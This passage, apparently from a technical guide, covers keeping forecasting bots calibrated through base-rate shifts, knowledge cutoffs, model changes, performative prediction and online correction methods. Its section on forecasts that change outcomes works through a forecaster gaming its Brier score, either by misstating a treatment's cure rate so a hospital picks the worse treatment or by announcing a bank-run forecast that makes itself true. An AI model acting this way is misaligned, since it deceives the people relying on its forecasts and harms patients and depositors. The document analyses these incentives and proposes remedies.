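old: −1.39 + 0.54 = −0.85, or 30%
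new: −0.62 + 0.54 = −0.08, or 48%

Only the base rate's part has changed. So for any evidence,

new log-odds = old log-odds + log-odds of new base rate − log-odds of old base rate

In this case the formula adds 0.77 to the log-odds of every forecast, which also turns 5% into 10% and 70% into 83%. It is Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and an offset of 0.77.

The formula works only if each outcome still comes with the same mix of evidence as before. That holds when a tester balances a set of questions by randomly removing some whose answer was "no". It fails if strikes have become more common only because rallies have. Suppose unions now hold rallies before 70% of ballots instead of 40%, but the chance of a strike is unchanged both with a rally and without one. The overall strike rate rises from 20% to 25%. The right forecast after a rally is still 30%, but the formula would raise it to 36%.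 The formula also counts the change twice if the bot has already read that strikes are up and raised its forecasts.

A developer may notice a change before enough ballots have resolved to measure the new rate. The developer can then estimate the rate from the forecasts alone with the Saerens–Latinne–Decaestecker method, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) lists as an adjustment of this kind. The method starts with a guess at the new rate, adjusts all the forecasts to fit, takes their average as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. In the example, the share of ballots with a rally rises from 40% to about 44%, which is enough for the method to produce an estimate of 35%. But the estimate has a standard deviation of about 4 points with 2,000 ballots and 20 points with 100. And if the extra rallies only reflect a change in union tactics, the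 method will show a rise in strikes that hasn't happened.

### A changed mix of questions

The bot in the section on groups gave 70% to political events that happened 60% of the time and to sporting events that happened 80% of the time. With equal numbers of each, it looked perfectly calibrated. If nine in ten of next year's questions are political, the observed rate will be

0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 80% = 62%

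The bot now looks overconfident by 8 points, although neither the bot nor politics has changed. If nine in ten questions were about sports, the rate would be 78% and the bot would look underconfident.

Correcting the forecasts separately for each topic prevents this. Once the bot gives 60% to the political events and 80% to the sporting ones, its forecasts match the outcomes under any mix of the two. But this protects only against changes in the mix of groups that the developer listed. If the political questions shift from national elections to local ones, and the bot is worse at those, its political forecasts will be miscalibrated again.

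Even when a model can search for news, its accuracy still depends on the mix of questions. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) gave several families of language models news about the events they had to forecast. The news improved accuracy in some subjects and reduced it in others, where the models put too much weight on rumours and recent events or lost track of a term's definition. So a search tool that improves forecasts this year could make them worse next year if the mix of subjects changes.

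### A changed relation between evidence and outcome

Now suppose unions start holding rallies before nearly every ballot as a routine bargaining tactic, and only 15% of ballots with a rally lead to a strike. In the old records, 240 of the 800 ballots with a rally (30%) led to strikes. Those records are still accurate about the past, but they all predate the change, so they can't show how often ballots with a rally lead to strikes now.

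Old data can't repair the forecasts here because the quantity the developer would take from it is the one that has changed. After a change in the base rate, by contrast, the developer can still use the old figures for how often rallies precede strikes and settlements, and after a change in the mix of questions, the old frequency for each group still holds. Someone who knows why unions changed their tactics might guess the new frequency well, but checking that guess takes new outcomes.

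The forecasts can also mislead. The bot now gives 30% to nearly every ballot, so a developer who watches only its forecasts will think strikes have become more common, when they have become rarer. Even after outcomes arrive, a drop from 70% to 62% in how often events happen doesn't show whether the base rate, the mix or the relation has changed.

### Tests on new subjects, languages and difficulty

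When a model rates its own answers, the event it predicts is that an answer is right, so the base rate is the model's accuracy, which falls on harder subjects. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 50%, while the evidence is distributed as before among right answers and among wrong answers. A calibrated confidence of 90% should then fall to 69%. A model that still writes 90% will look overconfident, which is one way the hard-easy effect can arise.

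A test across languages fits this account. *Shared Doubt* (2026) trained probes on a model's activations in some languages and tested them in others. The probes separated right answers from wrong ones best when the languages were closely related and shared a script. Their calibration was instead best when the model was about equally accurate in both languages, which the study attributes to a smaller change in the base rate of right answers. Accuracy often differs a lot between languages. Earlier work cited in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) also found that multilingual models are worse calibrated in languages with little training text.

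Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, measured how well a correction survives a change of questions. Their method doesn't need anyone to mark the answers. The model answers each question twice, and isotonic regression relabels the token probabilities of the first answer with how often the second one agreed. They tested it on nine reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters. These are the average calibration errors:

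| Test questions | No correction | Fitted on the same set | Fitted on a different set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.10 | 0.045 | 0.140 |
| Science and general knowledge | 0.29 | 0.094 | 0.180 |

On maths, a correction from a different set was worse than no correction, even though both sets contained maths problems. On the other questions, it removed more than a third of the error. It also helped when the language changed, lowering the error from 0.135 to 0.081.

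A second version held up better on a different set, with errors of 0.095 for maths and 0.157 for the other questions. It first trained a small model to predict agreement from the reasoning model's activations, then corrected that prediction. Both versions learn from agreement instead of right answers, so some of the failure may come from a change in how well agreement tracks accuracy. A correction fitted to answers marked right or wrong might carry over better or worse.

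The failure can go deeper than miscalibration. In *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026), She, Deng and colleagues studied medical question answering, where a system might search the literature only when a model seems unsure. They gave Qwen2.5-32B 500 questions from each of three sets:

| Questions | Accuracy without search | Gain from always searching | AUROC of confidence |
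|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 72.2% | +2.4 points | 0.781 |
| Health and biology | 80.8% | −1.4 points | 0.891 |
| Specialist medicine | 14.8% | +11.2 points | 0.506 |

On the specialist questions, where search helped most, the model's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. None of the five corrections tested raised the AUROC above 0.507 (0.5 is chance), so the best policy was to search every time.

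These AUROC values measure how well the model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, although the paper calls them a measure of calibration. Relabelling every specialist answer as 15% likely to be right would make the model almost perfectly calibrated on these questions, but it would give no reason to search for one answer rather than another. A correction that keeps the answers in the same order can't change the AUROC, so some of the five corrections could not have improved it.

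The exact value is uncertain, because the paper's tables give 0.506, 0.45 and, on a sample of 200, 0.39 for the same confidence measure on specialist questions. A value below 0.5 would mean that the model was more confident when it was wrong. By all three figures, higher confidence was no sign of a right answer.

She and colleagues repeated the test with the written confidence of five larger and newer models, using 200 questions from each set. Qwen3.7-Plus's AUROC fell from 0.869 on the licensing exam to 0.614 on the specialist questions, and GLM-5.1's fell from 0.842 to 0.538. The other three models scored between 0.41 and 0.53 on the specialist questions. The size of each fall is uncertain because the models made only 8 to 26 mistakes each on the exam, which makes the AUROC there a rough estimate. But it seems safe to conclude that a good record on ordinary exam questions doesn't guarantee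 useful confidence on specialist ones.

Confidence thresholds have the same problem. *SCOPE* (2026) let language models judge which of two responses was better, but only when their confidence passed a threshold meant to keep errors to 10%. This worked when the threshold was chosen and used on sets of similar difficulty. When it was chosen on an easy set and used on a harder one, the error rate rose to as much as 20%. When it was chosen on a harder set and used on an easier one, the error rate was 3.5% to 6.7%, so the system withheld judgment more often than it needed to.

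*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports a more extreme case. When the researchers set a threshold on one set of general-knowledge questions and used it on another, the system declined to answer anything. They conclude that the two sets were too different for thresholds to carry over. However, the system also declined everything when they set the threshold using only examples from the second set, so the confidence scores there may have been too weak to meet the target.

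Studies differ on how well learned confidence estimates transfer to new tasks. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes transferred between datasets that needed similar reasoning, but gave no consistent improvement when moved between factual recall, logic and maths. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reported that CoCal, a separate confidence model trained alongside the main one, remained well calibrated when moved from maths to factual questions. CALIBER's trained confidence estimates also improved on unfamiliar questions, but they were very poor to begin with.

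Nearly all these tests concern a model's confidence in its own answers. In event forecasting, the AIA Forecaster's Platt scaling kept about half its gain when the researchers fitted it on other questions. *CHAIN* (2026) presents a forecasting method that had the lowest calibration error of those compared on four sets of unfamiliar questions. The method's own developers made that comparison, and the ranking doesn't show how much calibration the method lost on unfamiliar questions.

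### Ageing knowledge

A model without search has no information about events after its training data ends. Suppose each fact it relies on, such as who leads a party, has a 2% chance of changing each month. The probability that a fact still holds is then 89% after 6 months, 67% after 20 and 59% after 26. A model that assigns each fact a 95% probability is slightly overconfident after 6 months and badly overconfident after 26. A correction fitted during the first few months will be much too weak by then.

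Gaps of this length are realistic. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on questions that closed from September 2026 onwards, roughly 20 to 26 months after the knowledge cutoffs it lists for them.

The best-known evidence that models become less accurate as their training data ages comes from Daily Oracle, a benchmark of questions generated from daily news. In backtests covering four years, accuracy fell by 21.5% on true-or-false questions and 11.3% on multiple-choice questions. Giving the models relevant articles reduced the decline but didn't remove it. The models tested are now several generations old. The figures also measure accuracy rather than calibration, and a model whose accuracy falls from 70% to 60% stays calibrated if its confidence falls by the same amount.

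Newer work shows that forecasts suddenly get worse at a model's knowledge cutoff. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), GPT-5.1's Brier score worsened by about 0.13 on questions from after its September 2024 cutoff, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 on questions from after its January 2025 cutoff. Because the cutoffs differ, a general rise in question difficulty can't explain both changes. Human forecasters on Metaculus found questions from before and after the cutoffs about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, while the models' average worsened from 0.11 to 0.24.

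A developer who fits a correction on questions from before the cutoff will mostly measure how well the model remembers the answers. A score of 0.11 seems to justify confident forecasts, whereas 0.24 is barely better than always answering 50%.

None of these studies measures how calibration changes as more time passes after a model's cutoff, so the 2% a month above is only an illustration. In their Polymarket study, for example, Li and colleagues treated all questions from after the cutoff alike, which they name as a limitation.

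### Replaced models

Moving to a newer model updates the knowledge behind the forecasts, but any existing correction was fitted to the old model. Suppose the old model needed a slope of 1.73 because its forecasts were too close to 50%, and the new model is already calibrated. The correction will turn the new model's accurate forecasts of 85% into 95%, which raises their expected log penalty from 0.42 to 0.49. If the new model is still better overall, the developer may not notice the problem.

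Models from the same period can need quite different corrections. In Dai and Wang's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro was much more overconfident than GPT-5.2.

*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* tested how far a model can change before a confidence estimator stops working. The researchers trained the estimator, CoCal, with one version of a model, then applied it to versions that had received other training. CoCal improved calibration and ranking at all three stages of one training method. When a second method rewarded both correctness and calibration, CoCal's improvements were less consistent later in training. The researchers think this reward changes the model's activations more because it adds reasoning about confidence. A correction may therefore still work after a small update, but probably won't after a switch to another company's model.

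### Questions that the record doesn't cover

A calibration record contains only questions that somebody asked and that later resolved. People often want forecasts of other kinds.

Causal questions never fully resolve. "How many measles cases would a vaccination law prevent?" compares a country with the law to the same country without it, and only one of those will exist. A model with a good record on conditional questions, such as how many cases there will be if the law passes, may still misjudge the law's effect, because an outbreak may prompt parliament to pass it. Randomised trials can settle some causal questions, but parliaments don't choose at random when to pass a law. The models that the Forecasting Research Institute tested did worse even on ordinary conditional questions than on unconditional ones.

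Questions about the distant future resolve too late to help forecasters correct their calibration. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) points out that the habits of good short-term forecasters may mislead them over longer periods. For example, expecting things to change slowly works well when forecasting the next month but may fail when forecasting the next decade.

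A small error shows how. Suppose a government has a 2% chance of falling each month, and a bot believes it is 1%:

| Period | True chance of survival | Bot's forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 98% | 99% | 1 point |
| One year | 78% | 89% | 10 points |
| Ten years | 9% | 30% | 21 points |

An 80% chance of detecting the one-point error would require about 1,000 independent one-month questions, because the error worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0001. A bot with an excellent short-term record could therefore make ten-year forecasts that are far off.

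The time left before a question resolves also affects which forecaster is more accurate. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), the paper on the Prophet Arena benchmark, found that forecasts by models and markets both generally improved as resolution approached. Some models beat the market at longer horizons, but the market responded faster to late news and was the most accurate near the end. These horizons are short by most standards, so the finding is weak evidence about questions that take years to resolve.

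A forecasting record is a poor test of the probabilities given to rare events. If a bot gives 0.1% to each of 300 independent disasters and none happens, its record looks faultless. But if each disaster had a 1% chance, ten times the bot's figure, there would still be about a 5% probability of seeing none.

Some questions never resolve because the source disappears or the wording is ambiguous. Suppose a bot gives 70% to each of 100 events, 80 of the questions resolve, and 56 of those 80 events happened. The observed rate is 70%, exactly matching the forecast, but the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 56% to 76%, depending on the other 20. If the ambiguous questions resemble the clear ones, the true rate is probably close to 70%. They may not, because ambiguous questions often come from messy events.

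### Forecasts that change the outcome

Publishing a forecast can change the probability of the event, a possibility we have ignored so far. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 50%. If the forecast is 50% or above, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the chance rises to 90%. Either 5% or 90% would then be a correct forecast.

Perdomo and colleagues named this subject performative prediction in 2020. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls a forecast a fixed point if it equals the chance of the event once people have seen the forecast. In the example, 5% and 90% are both fixed points, so calibration gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

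When a forecast can change the outcome, a proper score such as the Brier score rewards the forecaster for making the outcome predictable, whether or not it is good. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the forecaster announces 5%, but a 90% chance if the forecaster announces 90%, because that forecast starts a run. Either forecast would be correct, but the expected Brier penalty is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the first and 0.09 for the second. A forecaster who cares only about the score will announce 5%, which also happens to be better for the bank. If the two chances were 20% and 95%, the penalties would be 0.16 and 0.0475, and the forecaster would score better by announcing 95% and starting the run.

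With a smoother influence, the score can also reward a false forecast. Suppose the chance of failure is 24% plus a fifth of the forecast, so each extra 10 points in the forecast adds 2 points to the chance. The only fixed point is 30%:

| Forecast | Actual chance | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0.210 |
| 23.3% | 28.7% | 0.207 |

The lower forecast is wrong by more than 5 points, but it makes the outcome slightly easier to predict. If the forecast influences the outcome more strongly, so that the bank's chance of failing is 15% plus half the forecast, the best-scoring forecast is 0%, even though the bank then has a 15% chance of failing.

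For two outcomes and the Brier score, a bound given by Oesterheld and colleagues implies that the error in the best-scoring forecast is at most

influence × distance of the forecast from 50%

where influence is the change in the chance per unit of change in the forecast. For the 23.3% forecast this is 0.2 × 26.7 = 5.3 points, exactly the error in the table. They also prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it is at an extreme. In their simulations with five outcomes and random influences, errors above 5 or 10 points were common. These are toy models, and nobody knows how strongly real forecasts affect most events. A small bot in a tournament probably has no effect worth measuring, but a forecast that millions of depositors read could have a large one.

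### When no forecast can be right

Sometimes no correct forecast exists. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid pandemic. If the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, the government orders social distancing, which prevents the outbreak. Otherwise the government does nothing and the outbreak happens. A forecast of 90% therefore leads to no outbreak, a forecast of 10% leads to a certain one, and every other forecast is wrong for the same reason.

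The impossibility comes from the jump at 50%. If the response grows gradually with the forecast, at least one forecast is always correct. For instance, if the chance of an outbreak is 80% minus 0.6 times the forecast, a forecast of 50% is correct.

A warning that leads people to prevent the predicted event makes the forecaster's record worse. If a 90% forecast of an outbreak prompts the government to prevent it, the forecast receives a Brier penalty of 0.81, and a series of such forecasts would look severely overconfident. Shrinking them toward 50% would improve the record but might remove the reason for acting. Developers should therefore find out how people responded to such forecasts before correcting them.

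### Proposed remedies

Boeken and colleagues suggest forecasting the outcome separately for each possible response. The forecaster in the Covid example can say that an outbreak is certain without social distancing and won't happen with it. Both statements are correct whatever the government decides. Climate scientists similarly project temperatures for several levels of emissions.

Making a forecast conditional on the response works only if the forecast affects the event only through that response. A forecast of bank failure "if the regulator guarantees deposits" can still frighten depositors who don't trust the guarantee. The method also fails if something else influences both the response and the outcome, as an existing outbreak does with the vaccination law.

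Conditional forecasts can bring back an incentive to lie when they determine which action is taken. Suppose treatment A cures 50% of patients and treatment B cures 25%, and a hospital uses whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster gets an expected Brier penalty of 0.25, because the hospital chooses A and a 50% event is the hardest to predict. If the forecaster instead claims that A cures only 20%, the hospital chooses B, and the honest 25% forecast for B has an expected penalty of only about 0.19. Patients get the worse treatment, and the false forecast for A is never tested because nobody receives A.

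Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scores can't prevent such behaviour in general. They and the earlier researchers they discuss offer several ways around it:

| Remedy | How it would work for the two treatments | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | The hospital gives the less favoured treatment to 10% of patients and multiplies the penalties for those forecasts by 10 | Some patients knowingly get what looks like the worse treatment, and the large weights make scores noisy |
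| Reward good decisions | The forecaster's pay depends mainly on how many patients recover, with a small bonus for accuracy | The bonus must be too small to affect the choice, so the hospital needs to know roughly how far apart the treatments are |
| Score only the calibration gap | The hospital compares the forecast with the observed cure rate and subtracts the part due to luck | It needs several patients with the same forecast and treatment |

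When the hospital chooses treatments at random, the weights cancel the effect of how often it uses each one. The expected total is then the sum of the two forecasts' ordinary Brier penalties, which only honest forecasts minimise. The calibration gap in the last row is the corrected squared gap from the section on measuring calibration. It removes the reward for steering patients to the more predictable treatment, but it still doesn't penalise a false claim about a treatment that nobody receives.

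Changing the scoring rule is less promising. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no events, some proper rules can make the error arbitrarily small if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But those rules make accuracy matter vastly more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained with one could forecast badly over much of the probability range. For three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

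Some researchers prefer to separate the forecast from its effect on the outcome. During training, the developer records the outcomes that followed the last forecast and adjusts the next forecast to match them, without giving the model credit for changing them. Under suitable conditions, repeating this leads to a fixed point, where the forecast matches the outcomes that follow it. Training on an archive of past events also gives no credit for influence, because the outcomes happened before the model made its forecasts.

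The resulting forecasts match the probabilities they create, but they are not necessarily desirable. In one example, a newspaper's forecasts of a bank run have fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. If the newspaper keeps revising its forecast to match the chance it has just created, a forecast that starts at 59% ends at 10%, while one that starts at 61% ends at 90%.

Simpler precautions avoid a forecast's influence on the outcome instead of correcting for it. Some Covid forecasters kept to short horizons, which left little time for new public-health measures to change the number of cases. A developer can also keep some forecasts private until the questions resolve, and score only those. This tests the forecaster fairly, but only on how well it predicts what happens when nobody has read the forecast.

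## Keeping forecasts calibrated in use

A correction that worked last year may not work now, so a developer has to keep comparing forecasts with outcomes for as long as people use them. The routine has four steps:

1. Log every forecast on the day the system makes it.
2. Track the signed error as questions resolve.
3. Investigate when the error is larger than luck would explain.
4. Refit the correction, or withdraw the forecasts until there are enough outcomes to refit it.

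Each log entry needs the date, the deadline, the question's group, the model and prompt versions, the number of runs, and the probability before and after correction. Refitting the correction uses the uncorrected probabilities. Without the versions, nobody can later tell whether the results changed because of a new model or prompt, or because of events in the world.

### How many outcomes an alarm needs

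Suppose the events a bot calls 70% likely used to happen 70% of the time and now happen 60% of the time. After 50 such questions, the developer should expect about 30 events instead of 35. But a bot that was still calibrated would get anywhere from 29 to 41 in 95% of cases, so 30 proves nothing. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate to have an 80% chance of noticing the drop, it needs

((1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1)² ≈ 172 questions

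Detecting that events forecast at about 70% now happen 50% of the time takes about 44 independent questions with forecasts near 70%. Detecting a drop to 60% takes 172, and a drop to 65% takes about 680. If one in six of the bot's forecasts is near 70%, about 1,000 of its questions have to resolve to supply the 172.

If overconfidence affects the whole probability scale in the same way, pooling forecasts from across the scale detects it faster. Multiplying the log-odds by a slope of 0.48 turns 70% into 60%. About 100 questions from across the scale are enough to detect that slope if the forecasts are spread out like those of the invented bot with 60 questions.

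Frequent checks create false alarms. A developer who runs a 5% test on each month's new outcomes has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A running total called a CUSUM limits them. For the 70% forecasts, the developer adds 0.29 when the event fails to happen and subtracts 0.15 when it happens, keeping the total at or above zero. (These are the logarithms of 0.4/0.3 and 0.7/0.6, which compare how likely each outcome is if the true rate is 60% rather than 70%.) An alarm set at 3 goes off falsely about once in 1,000 resolved questions. If the true rate drops to 60%, the alarm takes about 100 questions on average to go off, and sometimes many more.

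Some alarms work without outcomes. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested several on two small Qwen3 models that chose among fixed options, such as news topics. Each test stream had 200 ordinary items followed by 200 from a changed source. Alarms based on the text or the model's confidence nearly always detected a new subject, but almost never detected a change in how often each option was correct. A test that counted how often the model chose each option detected that change in 95% to 99% of streams, after about 36 items. Its false-alarm rate was 6% for one model and 10% for the other, above the intended 5%. Such an alarm shows only that the model's answers have changed, so it can mislead, as it would in the earlier example of routine union rallies.

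### Late and early outcomes

Suppose a bot takes on 100 new questions each month, all asking whether something will happen within 12 months. It gives each a 40% chance, which is right, and the events are spread evenly over the year. Because "yes" answers arrive early and "no" answers only at the deadline, the record after 15 months looks like this:

| Questions | Asked | Resolved "yes" | Resolved "no" | Still open |
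|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline passed | 400 | 160 | 240 | 0 |
| Deadline still ahead | 1,100 | 220 | 0 | 880 |
| All | 1,500 | 380 | 240 | 880 |

Among questions whose deadline has passed, 40% resolved "yes", which matches the bot's average forecast. Among all resolved questions, 61% did, which makes its forecasts look 21 points too low. The log should therefore sort questions by deadline rather than by resolution date.

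This means waiting a year, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. A faster check is to compare the number of events that have happened so far with the number expected by now. In this example, 10 of every 100 questions should resolve "yes" within three months. If 20 did, either the forecasts or the assumption about timing would be wrong. Asking the bot how likely the event is by each of several deadlines also tests the timing.

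### Repairs and their assumptions

| Repair | What it needs | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reweight old questions | The new mix of groups | How often events happen within each group, at each forecast |
| Adjust for a new base rate | The new rate | The mix of evidence that comes with each outcome |
| Refit on a recent window | Recent outcomes | Conditions between the window and the new forecasts |
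| Multicalibrate in advance | Many old outcomes and a good list of groups | How often events happen, given what the forecaster knows |

Reweighting weights each old question by its group's share of the new questions divided by that group's share of the old ones. If a record contains 200 political and 200 sporting questions, and 90% of next year's questions will be political, each political question counts 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times and each sporting one 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times. The developer then fits the usual correction to the weighted record. Because the weights are uneven, these 400 questions carry only as much information as about 244 equally weighted ones. Reweighting can't help with a kind of question that the record doesn't contain.

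Refitting on a window is the only one of these repairs that can follow a change in the relation between evidence and outcome. The difficulty is choosing its length. Suppose 20 forecasts near 70% resolve each month, and the true frequency of those events falls by one point a month:

| Window | Error from old data | Typical error from luck | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 points | 5.9 points | 6.1 points |
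| 6 months | 3 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| 12 months | 6 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 24 months | 12 | 2.1 | 12.2 |

Six months is best here. If outcomes take three months to arrive, every window has another three points of error from old data.

In 2022 Kim and colleagues showed that multicalibration can protect forecasts before anyone knows what the new mix will be, a property they called universal adaptability. The reason is that the average error under a new mix equals the old average of

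weight × (forecast − outcome)

with the same weights as in reweighting. If the weights depend only on groups on the developer's list, and the average error in each group is small, the new average must be small too. If the bot's average error is at most 2 points in both politics and sport, it is at most 2 points under any mix of the two.

The protection covers only changes that the list can describe. If the list includes topics and time horizons but not their combinations, a shift toward political questions with short time horizons could still make the forecasts miscalibrated.

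A developer should test any refit on outcomes it hasn't used. Saeed and colleagues retrained their models on new material and kept an update only if it passed a significance test on 80 held-out items without doing much damage elsewhere. The test correctly rejected every update when nothing had changed. But with the larger model it also rejected a useful update in all three runs, because 80 items were too few to confirm accuracy gains of 2.5 to 7.5 points. Refitting a calibration rule involves the same trade-off between rejecting useless updates and missing useful ones. If none of the assumptions in the table is believable and there are few new outcomes, withdrawing the forecasts is safer than guessing how to fix them.

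### What can be guaranteed without assumptions

In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a forecaster who follows Bayes' rule and learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. This certainty is only the forecaster's own belief, and it can be wrong. Forecaster C, whose 99% forecasts came true 70% of the time, could have been just as certain.

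Oakes proved in 1985 that no fixed rule for turning past outcomes into forecasts is calibrated on every possible sequence. Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, show how to construct a sequence on which any given rule fails. The event happens whenever the forecast is 50% or lower and doesn't happen whenever it is higher, so every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points.

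Foster and Vohra got around this in 1998 by letting the forecaster choose at random between forecasts. The outcome may depend on the odds of each choice, but not on which forecast the forecaster draws.

A later version by Foster shows how this works. Suppose a forecaster uses only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. So far, its 60% forecasts have come with five more rainy days than they predicted, and its 70% forecasts with five fewer. The forecaster tosses a coin between the two:

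| Weather | If the coin picks 60% | If the coin picks 70% | Average change in total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Error grows by 0.4 | Error shrinks by 0.3 | +0.05 |
| Dry | Error shrinks by 0.6 | Error grows by 0.7 | +0.05 |

Unless some forecast value is exactly on target, there is always a neighbouring pair where the lower value has been too low and the higher one too high, because 0% can't be too high and 100% can't be too low. The forecaster tosses a coin to choose between the two, using a weighted coin if their errors differ in size. Whatever the weather, the total error then grows by an average of only 0.05 a day, or 5 percentage points per forecast. Smaller steps between forecast values reduce it further.

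Calibration of this kind needn't be informative. When Gupta and Ramdas ran Foster's method on historical rain records, it ended up forecasting the average frequency of rain every day, just as forecaster A does. They make it useful by first sorting the days with an informative forecaster's probabilities, then running Foster's method separately within each bin. For this combination, they prove that the expected calibration error is at most

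ε/2 + 2/(ε√T)

where ε is the width of the bins and T the number of outcomes. With 10-point bins and 10,000 outcomes, the limit is 0.25. With 400 outcomes it is above 1, so it promises nothing. The method also can't help when people react to the published forecast itself, as in the earlier Covid example.

### Corrections that update after every outcome

Online Platt scaling starts with a slope of 1 and an offset of 0, then adjusts both whenever a question resolves. In the simplest version,

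new slope = slope + η × (y − p) × log-odds of the original forecast
new offset = offset + η × (y − p)

where p is the corrected forecast, y the outcome and η a small step size. If a 70% forecast fails and η is 0.05, the slope falls to 0.970 and the offset to −0.035, so the next 70% becomes 68.7%. Gupta and Ramdas use a more efficient version that also adapts the size of its steps.

"Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating" proves that, on any sequence, the total log penalty of online Platt scaling stays close to that of the best single Platt correction chosen in hindsight. This doesn't guarantee calibration, because even the best single correction may be poor. A further step called tracking replaces each corrected forecast with how often events happened after earlier forecasts in the same bin. If events happened 85% of the time after earlier forecasts between 70% and 80%, the next forecast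 in that range becomes 85%.

Gupta and Ramdas tested these methods on four problems, such as predicting which bank customers would open a deposit account, and created drift by sorting the cases. None of the forecasts came from language models. Online Platt scaling beat a fixed correction, and tracking did best. Refitting at regular intervals did almost as well as online scaling on the real data, but much worse in some simulations.

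Adaptive conformal prediction does something similar for prediction sets, which are ranges or lists of answers that should include the truth at a stated rate. Ordinary conformal prediction uses past errors to choose the width of a range. With 99 past measles forecasts, for example, a range that extends by the 90th smallest error on either side of the new forecast should contain the outcome at least 90% of the time. This holds if the new question is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information.

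Gibbs and Candès dropped that assumption in 2021 by changing the width after each outcome:

new allowed miss rate = old allowed miss rate + γ × (target miss rate − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the set and 0 if not. With a 10% target and γ = 0.02, each miss lowers the allowed rate by 1.8 points, which widens the next set, and each hit raises it by 0.2 points. The raises and cuts cancel out only if one set in ten misses. After 1,000 outcomes, the miss rate must be within 4.6 points of 10%, whatever those outcomes are.

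This guarantee can also hold for useless forecasts. Someone who answered "any number at all" nine times out of ten and gave an empty range the tenth time would still meet the target. On a yes-or-no question, the set can only be "yes", "no", both or neither, so it doesn't supply a probability.

Both online methods assume that each outcome arrives before the next forecast. A bot that makes 10 forecasts a day on 90-day questions will have made about 900 unadjusted forecasts before the first outcomes arrive. If one election then settles 30 of them at once, the method counts that one surprise as 30 separate ones. Early "yes" resolutions push the offset up, so updates should wait for each question's deadline.

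### Tests on language models

The most relevant test for event forecasting, in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, used fixed corrections instead of online ones. The researchers developed them on Metaculus and Polymarket questions that resolved before August 2025, then tested them on later questions from the same sites and from Kalshi. These are the results for Qwen3-32B:

| Correction | ECE, same sites | ECE, Kalshi | Brier score, Kalshi |
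|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.111 | 0.097 | 0.238 |
| Platt-style scaling | 0.079 | 0.148 | 0.251 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.040 | 0.141 | 0.244 |
| Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | 0.046 | 0.059 | 0.228 |

The simple corrections still helped after a few months, but they made the forecasts worse on questions from a different website. The Platt-style rule used the probability where the usual version uses log-odds, so ordinary Platt scaling might have done somewhat better or worse. The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator is a small language model that reads the question along with the original forecast, so it can correct different kinds of question differently. It was trained on 7,824 resolved questions and human forecasts on them, far more data than most developers have.

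There is less evidence on updating corrections as results arrive. *Agora* (2026), a system that assigns tasks to AI agents, can adjust its confidence correction each time software tests show whether an answer is right. Without reliable feedback, it keeps the correction fixed. The paper uses the true answers only to estimate the most that such feedback could achieve.

Saeed and colleagues tested ordinary conformal sets, not adaptive ones, under nine kinds of change. The system answered only when the set contained a single option. With a target miss rate of 10% for the sets, 24.5% of the smaller model's answers were wrong, and 12.1% of the larger model's. This doesn't contradict the theory, which limits how often the sets leave out the correct option, not how often the answers given are wrong. But a user who read "90%" as the accuracy of those answers would be misled.

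### Revising forecasts when news arrives

A forecast can also become outdated before its question resolves, even without any news. If an event has a 40% chance of happening within a year at a steady risk, and six months pass without it, the chance for the remaining six months is about 23%. A bot that keeps its forecast at 40% is then overestimating the chance.

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) tested six small models on 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a later news item. It compared each model's revision with the change in the human crowd's forecast. The two matched in direction (up, down or unchanged) in only 21% to 35% of cases, while random guessing among the three would match a third of the time. In a separate test that asked only for the direction, the best model matched 49% of the time, which is the closest support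 for the claim in the paper's summary that models often get the direction right. The two larger models did worse when they were also given all the earlier news.

The test put the models at a disadvantage in some ways. They gave their forecasts on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't revise one by five percentage points. The crowd may also have been reacting to something other than the chosen article. The largest model tested had only 8 billion parameters. Newer models did better in Jhang's short scenes, where their probabilities moved in the right direction on average. No study cited here shows whether current models revise real forecasts by the right amount.

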